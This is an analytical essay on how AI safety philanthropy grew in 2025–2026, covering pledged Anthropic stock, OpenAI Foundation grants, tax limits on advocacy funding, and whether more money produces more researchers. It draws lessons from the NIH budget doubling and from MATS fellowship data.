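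The 2025 column adds up to about $540 million and the 2026 column to about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about three-quarters to 56%, so the field would depend less on it even though its giving rose 2.5-fold. But these totals are uncertain. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy had been in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, about as much as the table shows for 2025, so the two counts must cover different things. The table may also miss direct gifts from the more than 20 individual donors Coefficient Giving advises.

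### Promised, owned and paid

*"Voluntary, revocable"* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out how much Anthropic stock is meant for charity. The table values the stock at $83 a share, the price Anthropic sold its shares for.

| Source | Value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has contributed the shares but has announced no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
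| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

These values change daily. Excluding the founders' pledge, the total fell from about $156 billion on the first day of trading, when the shares were at about $95, to about $144 billion two trading days later. One percent of the lower figure is still $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

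How much will go to AI safety is unclear. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company's own safety research will stay inside the company, and that the new fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its one detailed example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Most of the company's other gifts that Canelakes describes are also for purposes other than safety: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

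The OpenAI Foundation is further along in giving its money away. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion in OpenAI stock and rights to stock at the end, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That year it gave away about $41 million, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes the recipients as community nonprofits doing work such as job training and mental health support for veterans. By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

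Most of that $1 billion is not for AI safety in the sense used here. The foundation announced $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease in April and $250 million for work on AI's economic effects in May. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. The safety money comes from the AI Resilience programme, which was finalising more than $130 million in grants in June. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for the programme: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, though Zaremba did not say how the foundation divided the money. The $250 million in the table of funders is therefore probably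 too high for a narrow definition of AI safety.

### Rich research groups and poor campaigns

In the spring of 2026, some people in the field said that research charities had plenty of money while political advocacy was short of it. Both can be true because American tax law treats the two differently. Research groups are usually 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct gifts to them, but the charities may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support candidates. Groups under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, but gifts to them are not deductible. If a donor saves 40 cents in tax on each dollar deducted, giving $1 million to a research charity costs $600,000 after tax, compared with the full $1 million for a lobbying group.

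Good Ventures has the largest pool of money, but as a private foundation it can't pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. If research charities already have money for every project that meets a funder's standards, another $10 million from Good Ventures adds little. The same sum from an individual donor might double the budget of a lobbying group that has been turning work away.

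Someone who had run an advocacy group estimated that American AI policy had three researchers for every advocate. They thought the ratio should be reversed, because good proposals achieve nothing unless somebody drafts them as bills and persuades legislators to pass them. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that more advocates would succeed. A badly run campaign can also turn politicians against the cause, which is harder to undo than a bad research paper.

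Anthropic's wealth will not automatically correct the imbalance. The company has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors recommend gifts later. These funds mostly give to other charities. The founders could spend their own money on politics, as the company already does. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole budget for 2025, so the shortage may already have eased for groups whose aims Anthropic shares.

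For other groups, the donor's identity matters more than the amount. Coefficient Giving wrote that right-of-centre policy groups benefit from visibly right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from visibly European ones. New money from San Francisco does little for either. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, to which Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties. A conservative think tank that accepted money from these donors could lose influence with the officials it hoped to persuade.

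Good Ventures has also stopped funding some work that it could legally support, including the work of groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear thinking and AI risk, and research on whether AI systems might be conscious. New donors can fund this work instead. Longview runs a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare.

### Grants two to five times as good

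Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it could typically offer outside donors grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. Good Ventures would make those grants first if it could, so something other than their quality must be stopping it, such as its choice of causes or a grantee's need for other donors.

So the field may be able to absorb more money from other donors even if it cannot absorb more from Good Ventures. How much more depends on how fast returns fall. If returns are logarithmic, outside donors could multiply their spending on such grants by two to five before the next grant was only as good as Good Ventures' marginal one. If returns fall as steeply as Open Philanthropy's old American grants suggest, those donors could increase their spending by only 28% to 78%.

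Part of the ratio may come from matching. Some grantees will take a dollar from Good Ventures only when they have raised about a dollar elsewhere, so an outside donor's dollar brings them about two. If such a group does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, those two dollars do as much good as three dollars of marginal grants. Good Ventures' dollar would have done one dollar's worth of good elsewhere, so the outside donor's dollar adds two dollars' worth, twice as much as a marginal grant, even though the group is only 50% more cost-effective.

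Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind the ratio, and it was trying to attract donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. The ratio also predates most of the growth of 2026. New donors will presumably fund the best of these grants first, which would lower the ratio for the rest. But if Good Ventures has since lowered its own bar, the ratio for the remaining grants would rise.

A donor already committed to AI safety can choose between two grants that reduce the same risk without settling how likely a catastrophe is, because that probability, p, cancels out of the ratio used to compare them, as it does in a dedicated pool.

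### Worries about a flood of money

Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The new funders face the same shortage of grantmakers that held back Coefficient Giving. In *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the OpenAI Foundation advertised for a "founding grantmaker" who would investigate proposals, recommend grants to the board, and find founders for organisations that do not yet exist. By one count, the foundation had two people working on AI safety grants in 2026. If it gives the expected $250 million, each would handle an average of $125 million, about nine times the average per grantmaker at Coefficient Giving.

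If nobody can judge the projects, donors may wait to give. American donor-advised funds held more than $326 billion in 2024, the law does not require them to pay anything out, and more than a third of accounts make no grants in a given year. Donors could therefore set aside a large sum for AI safety while researchers receive very little of it. Some observers expect AI donors to move faster. Adam Nash, who runs a company that offers donor-advised funds, told Pollard that people working in AI "are giving now", though such companies have an interest in saying that their customers give.

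In notes for a talk, Manifund (2025) blamed the way grants work as well as the number of grantmakers. Grants are slow and restrictive, and funders play "funder chicken", in which each waits for another to commit first. Funders also base grants on what the work costs rather than what it is worth, so a group that produces something very valuable for $200,000 gets little reward for it. Manifund has experimented with impact markets, in which investors pay for a project at the start and funders buy the results later if it succeeds. Grantmakers would not have to predict which projects will work, but they would still have to recognise good safety research once it was finished, which the field has also found difficult.

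Critics also worry that fast money goes to people the grantmakers already know. They point out that most AI governance funding goes through a few institutions in a few cities, while people in places such as Lagos, Nairobi and Jakarta draft policies and run courses without pay. They want funders to judge the work itself and send scouts to find people outside their networks. Other critics want funders to publish a scoring sheet that gives points for specified achievements, as many ordinary foundations do. This would help applicants who don't know anyone at a foundation. But a homelessness charity can count the people it houses, whereas nobody knows how many citations or meetings with legislators correspond to a given fall in AI risk. A scoring sheet could therefore make AI safety funding decisions more consistent without improving them.

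Donors' ties to AI companies are the hardest of these problems to remove. Critics expect that if Anthropic's staff pay for most AI safety work, they will favour technical research and neglect campaigns to halt AI development, because Anthropic's strategy depends on safety research keeping up with that development. The donors would also have less to give if such a campaign succeeded. The older funding has this problem too, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

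One way to limit a donor's influence over grantees is to have someone else choose them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, the British government's fund for alignment research, so that OpenAI does not have to pick the researchers itself. Another way is to put independent people in charge. In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had joined its board. Under both arrangements, the donor can still stop giving. Grantees can protect themselves better by refusing to take most of their income from any one company's shareholders, but only if there are enough other donors.

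### What persuaded the new donors

A person deciding whether to give to AI safety at all is in a different position from a foundation that already runs a programme. Suppose a donor thinks that Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant would do as much good as a malaria grant if p were 10%. An AI safety grant twice as cost-effective would match the malaria grant at a p of 5%, and one five times as cost-effective would match it at 2%. Raising this donor's estimate of p from 1% to 8% could therefore move the whole gift from malaria to AI safety.

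With thousands of such donors, even modest changes in belief could move a lot of money. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. If they all put p at 5%, and the estimate at which each would choose AI safety over other causes varied evenly between zero and 20%, a quarter of them would give to AI safety. If they all raised p to 10%, half of them would, and the money would double. These assumptions are invented, and people who work at an AI company may have opinions too settled for a new estimate to change.

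There is little evidence so far that a numerical estimate of AI risk persuaded any of the large donors to give. Pollard recounts that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students. Amodei also wrote about his own donations for GiveWell in 2010, so their interest in effective giving began long before they were rich. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard as an outside observer that AI wealth carries a sense of both "extreme peril" and great promise, which he expects will make its owners give sooner.

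Longer-serving Anthropic employees have also had a financial incentive to give. The company matches their gifts three to one, so a donor who gives up one share sends four to charity. The match is a strong reason to give something, but it favours AI safety over malaria only if it covers gifts to AI safety and not gifts to malaria charities.

Zaremba, who left research at OpenAI to run the foundation's resilience programme, wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, and that the foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, arguing that society must prepare for what AI does as well as make the models safer. This belief led the foundation to direct some of its money to biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people. It is about which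 dangers matter and which remedies work, and a more exact value of p would not have settled either question.

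## Does more money produce more researchers? US biomedical research and AI safety training

When a funder spends more on a field, the field may gain researchers, or its existing researchers may cost more. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, writes this as an equation. If people are the only input, spending equals the number of researchers times their average wage. Doubling the spending could therefore double the number, double the wage, or raise both by less than double. Part (a) of the funders' claim assumes that the number is hard to raise quickly. Economists have tested that assumption on American science, where government budgets have jumped several times.

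### Pay rises in American research

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal research spending with scientists' and engineers' pay in a large government survey of households. The analysis covered 1968 to 1994, according to Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to higher pay, at least in the short run, so a large part of each increase in spending went into higher wages. Goolsbee therefore thought the usual estimates of what government research money achieves might be 30 to 50% too high.

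During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of GDP. Goolsbee's estimates, reported by Romer, are that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. A laboratory that spent its whole budget on physicists and received 11% more money could have hired only about 4.5% more of them.

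The higher wages also hurt employers who received no government money, such as computer makers, which had to pay more for electrical engineers. AI safety groups could face the same problem if the largest funder pays for higher salaries at some of them and the rest have to match those salaries or lose staff.

Supply from abroad was more flexible. According to Romer, the number of American science and engineering doctorates awarded each year to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to about 10,000 between 1986 and 1995, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Romer suspected that American students responded slowly partly because they didn't know what scientists earned. When a research assistant asked 60 leading science and engineering departments for application materials, none sent figures on their graduates' pay, but seven of ten business schools did.

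### The doubling of the NIH budget

A much larger test came when the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of basic biological research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how the money affected scientists' careers.

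The budget grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66% after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research, so research costs rose only about 6% faster than consumer prices. This is a much smaller effect on costs than Goolsbee's results would suggest. Immigration probably helped keep costs down, since many of the extra postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) came from abroad. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* explains that the NIH also limits the salaries it will pay, which holds down the index of research costs.

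But the number of people grew far less than the money. Postdocs in the biological sciences increased by 18% and senior faculty in the life sciences by 13%, and the number of principal investigators, who run their own laboratories, barely changed. The table, which covers the NIH's standard grants for new projects, shows where some of the money went instead.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
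| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Share of proposals funded | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

Between 1997 and 2003 the total value of these grants slightly more than doubled. The number of grants rose by 30% and their average size by 59%. Larger grants also accounted for much of the increase in Coefficient Giving's spending after 2024.

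It is hard to tell how much extra science the NIH got from the doubling. The number of American biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen cite an earlier study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. It found only a small difference in how much they published, though a larger one for younger scientists. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling.

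After 2003 the NIH budget stopped growing, and by 2007 it had lost 6.6% of its value to inflation. Scientists who had trained during the boom now had to compete for fewer grants, so they applied more often. Proposals rose by 18% between 2003 and 2006, while grants fell by 20%. According to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*, the share of applicants who succeeded fell from about 30% in 2000 to 15% some 15 years later, partly because there were more investigators and partly because the NIH had moved money to other uses.

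Freeman and Van Reenen's explanation is that a field needs many more recruits while it is growing than afterwards. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and loses 5% of them each year. To grow by 200 a year and reach 2,000 in five years, it has to recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 recruits a year to stay at 2,000, so its training programmes are nearly three times the size it needs.

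Fast growth is also more disruptive. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, adding 1,000 people over five years causes twice as much disruption as adding them over ten. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommended gradual growth. They also suggested that grants include an extra payment for universities to save, then spend on researchers when budgets level off. AI safety groups whose funding depends on AI companies' share prices have at least as much reason to save.

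### The price of changing subject

A funder that can't wait for students to graduate can try to attract established scientists from other subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what this costs using the NIH's calls for research on particular topics. An algorithm scored how similar each call was to a scientist's past papers, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Myers then estimated how much extra money would make up for a call being less similar to a scientist's past work.

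Scientists needed about four times as much expected grant money to make a small change of direction, one standard deviation on the similarity scale. An early draft of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year. To show how small the change is, Myers describes a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same species, and a project of average similarity would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV. The scientist would need the fourfold increase to be as willing to do the DNA vaccine project as the dengue one.

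Myers found that the targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than offset the extra cost.

When scientists decided whether to apply for a grant, its similarity to their existing work mattered far more than its size, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). A grantmaker who finds a safety problem close to a professor's existing work may therefore achieve more than one who offers a much larger grant for an unfamiliar problem. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy's early staff spent so long discussing possible projects with each machine learning professor.

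Scientists who do change subject tend to produce less influential work at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, studied 26 million papers published from 1970 to 2015. They measured how far each paper departed from its authors' recent work by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited before. Papers closest to their authors' earlier work had a 7.4% chance of being among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% for those furthest from it. The gap narrowed but remained when they compared papers by the same person.

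Many scientists can change subject within months, as they did in 2020 to study COVID-19. Papers on the disease departed much further from their authors' earlier work than other papers did, even though the penalty for changing subject remained severe. Scientists moved because of the emergency as well as the money. A machine learning researcher who becomes more worried about AI might likewise need less money to work on safety. In that case, higher estimates of the risk among researchers would ease the shortage of people, even if funders' estimates stayed the same.

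Citations are an imperfect measure here because a new field has fewer established results for newcomers to learn. Many safety researchers also come from machine learning and still cite its literature, so by this measure they have not moved far from their original field.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral applicants who change discipline are also less likely to be admitted, but that a reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three-quarters of the disadvantage. The switchers who were admitted were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A newcomer to AI safety may therefore benefit greatly from a few months with an established researcher, though the reference may matter as much as the training.

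### MATS and its applicants

The best-documented programme of this kind is MATS, which grew from five fellows in its first group to 126 offers in summer 2026. Besides teaching, it offers each fellow in the group starting in January 2027 a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, free housing and, if needed, a visa.

Coefficient Giving has reported that MATS admits 4–7% of applicants. This rate depends heavily on how many people apply, so a low rate doesn't prove that talented people are plentiful and places are scarce. If 150 applicants are good enough for 100 places, the admission rate is 10% when 1,000 people apply and 5% when 2,000 do, even if none of the extra thousand is suitable. MATS also encourages rejected applicants to try again, and some get in after many attempts. As with the NIH, applications can rise partly because the same people apply more often.

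MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a better idea of the supply.

| Summer 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or research group | 189 |
| Offered a place | 126 |

With more places, MATS could have admitted 189 people, half again as many as it did, all of them ranked by at least one mentor. Even more applicants may have been suitable. MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 places, so a mentor with room for one or two fellows had little reason to rank many applicants. Automated scoring, the step that removed the most people, was meant to cut the pool to a size that mentors could review. Some of the 1,187 people it removed might have impressed a mentor who had time to read their applications.

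A shortage of willing mentors did not limit admissions to MATS in the winter of 2024–25. According to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take only 80. Some of the 87 may have been less able to supervise than others, but with more money for places and staff, MATS could have trained more people.

It is harder to establish whether those people would have become useful researchers. MATS most recently reported that 75% of those who took part before 2026 work in the field, a little below the share Coefficient Giving reported. Both shares are high for a research career. Freeman and Van Reenen estimated that at most 20–30% of the larger number of biomedical postdocs in the 2000s could expect jobs in academic research. But MATS selects people who already want to work on AI safety, and many would have found another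 way into the field. MATS could test its effect by tracking the 63 applicants whom mentors ranked but who were left on the waiting list. They would be a fairly good comparison group, although mentors had preferred the people who got offers.

In a 2025 MATS survey answered by 123 former fellows, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Respondents were probably more successful than other fellows. Even so, their answers suggest that the programme is valuable partly because it helps employers recognise good researchers. This is useful when funders and employers have little time to check applicants, but it means the programme adds fewer researchers than it graduates.

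### The jobs that stay open

For *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot's staff spoke to more than ten hiring managers at AI safety organisations, across research, policy and communications. The managers said they had most trouble finding people who could lead a piece of work independently and who also cared about the risks of AI.

Job advertisements fit this account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four were open to people starting their careers, while about 32 had explicitly senior titles. The count leaves out jobs that organisations fill through their networks, and eight organisations are a small part of the field. But by one estimate, AI safety fellowships of all kinds will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than Abramovitch's rough estimate of everyone now working in the field. There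 won't be enough jobs for them unless many go to AI companies or governments, or already had safety jobs.

This looks much like biomedicine after 1998, when new money increased the number of postdocs much more easily than the number of people running laboratories. Employers seem to value the training that fellowships provide but lack the managers to hire many of the people who complete it. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI organisations most often recommended BlueDot's courses as the best way for job-seekers to improve their skills, followed by several fellowships, including MATS.

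Founders can ease this shortage, because each new organisation creates jobs that its founders supervise. About 10% of former MATS fellows have helped to start an organisation or research team, according to *Applying to MATS*, which counts more than 30 such groups. If each group employed ten people, together they would provide at least 300 jobs, enough for more than half of the 500 or so researchers MATS had trained by 2026. MATS has since added a track for people who want to found organisations.

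AI companies also want to hire these experienced people, and Berger wrote that some could earn millions of dollars a year there. At that salary, a grant that would pay for ten researchers at $200,000 each might pay for only one. The companies also employ many safety researchers. If a nonprofit hires one of them, the field does not grow, though society may gain from having more of the work done independently. Romer similarly argued, about government subsidies, that one firm can always hire more scientists, but if the total is fixed, they have to come from other firms.

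It is unclear how many trained researchers the companies hire. In the 2025 survey of former MATS fellows, 94% of those from the most recent group counted as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at leading AI companies, so nearly all were in both categories. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also help train new researchers as mentors at MATS.

### Where AI safety differs from biomedicine

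Biomedical training is much slower than AI safety training. In 2005 scientists were on average almost 43 when they won their first standard NIH grant to run their own project. A MATS fellowship initially lasts 12 weeks, and many fellows already know how to program and train AI models. MATS also grew about 25-fold in under five years, which is faster than any medical school could expand. Studies of biomedicine therefore probably overstate how long it takes to produce junior safety researchers. They may be a better guide to how long it takes to produce managers, who need years of experience.

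AI safety donors also spend far too little to have much effect on what machine learning engineers earn, whereas the government was such a major employer of physicists and aeronautical engineers that its spending raised their pay. Donors who pay the going rate can therefore hire more engineers without raising pay across the market, provided the engineers are willing to switch to AI safety. However, the going rate is high, and companies largely set it.

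Money can also buy equipment and computing. In the 1990s American universities spent only 5–7% of their research budgets on equipment, but MATS gives each fellow more for computing than for living expenses. As AI systems take over more of the research, funders may be able to pay for more research without finding more researchers, although somebody still has to choose the problems and check the results. The older studies could be badly out of date on this point.

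Freeman and Van Reenen's advice also assumes plenty of time. They favoured younger scientists over equally good older ones because the young have more years to use what they learn. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, a researcher of 30 and one of 50 both have ten years to use what they learn before then. Short timelines also weaken the case for gradual growth, because a funder may accept twice the disruption to have the researchers five years sooner.

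### Decisions made years before

Open Philanthropy spent heavily on recruitment before the recent boom. Claire, who led its team building the community of people working on the long-term future, reported that the team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The money also supported work on risks other than AI. The team began to favour programmes such as scholarships, which did less good per dollar than some alternatives but took less of the staff's and grantees' time. This made sense because money was plentiful and people were scarce.

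Claire gave two main reasons for thinking more of these projects were worth funding. Research suggested that earlier grants had brought in promising people at a reasonable cost, and donors had much more money than before. Neither reason involved a higher estimate of the danger. Claire also thought the team should have hired more people, sooner.

Delays of this kind matter because people take years to gain experience. Suppose that one fellow in five can lead a research team five years after training (an invented figure). To have 100 more leaders in 2026, funders would have had to train 500 fellows by 2021. MATS was only starting then, and took until 2026 to train that many. So the shortage of leaders in 2026 depended partly on what funders had believed in 2019. If Open Philanthropy's leaders had expected in 2019 that transformative AI would arrive by 2030, they would have had a strong reason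 to start training people on a larger scale, even if they had thought AI no more dangerous than they already did.

Funders who changed their minds in 2026 could pay more, recruit from AI companies or buy computing power, but they had missed the chance to train people in 2019. On the same assumption, fellows who start at MATS in January 2027 will be ready to lead teams in about 2032. A funder who expects transformative AI by 2029 should value them mainly for their work as junior researchers. A funder who expects it in 2040 should also count the teams they may later lead, which is a reason to fund many more fellows now.
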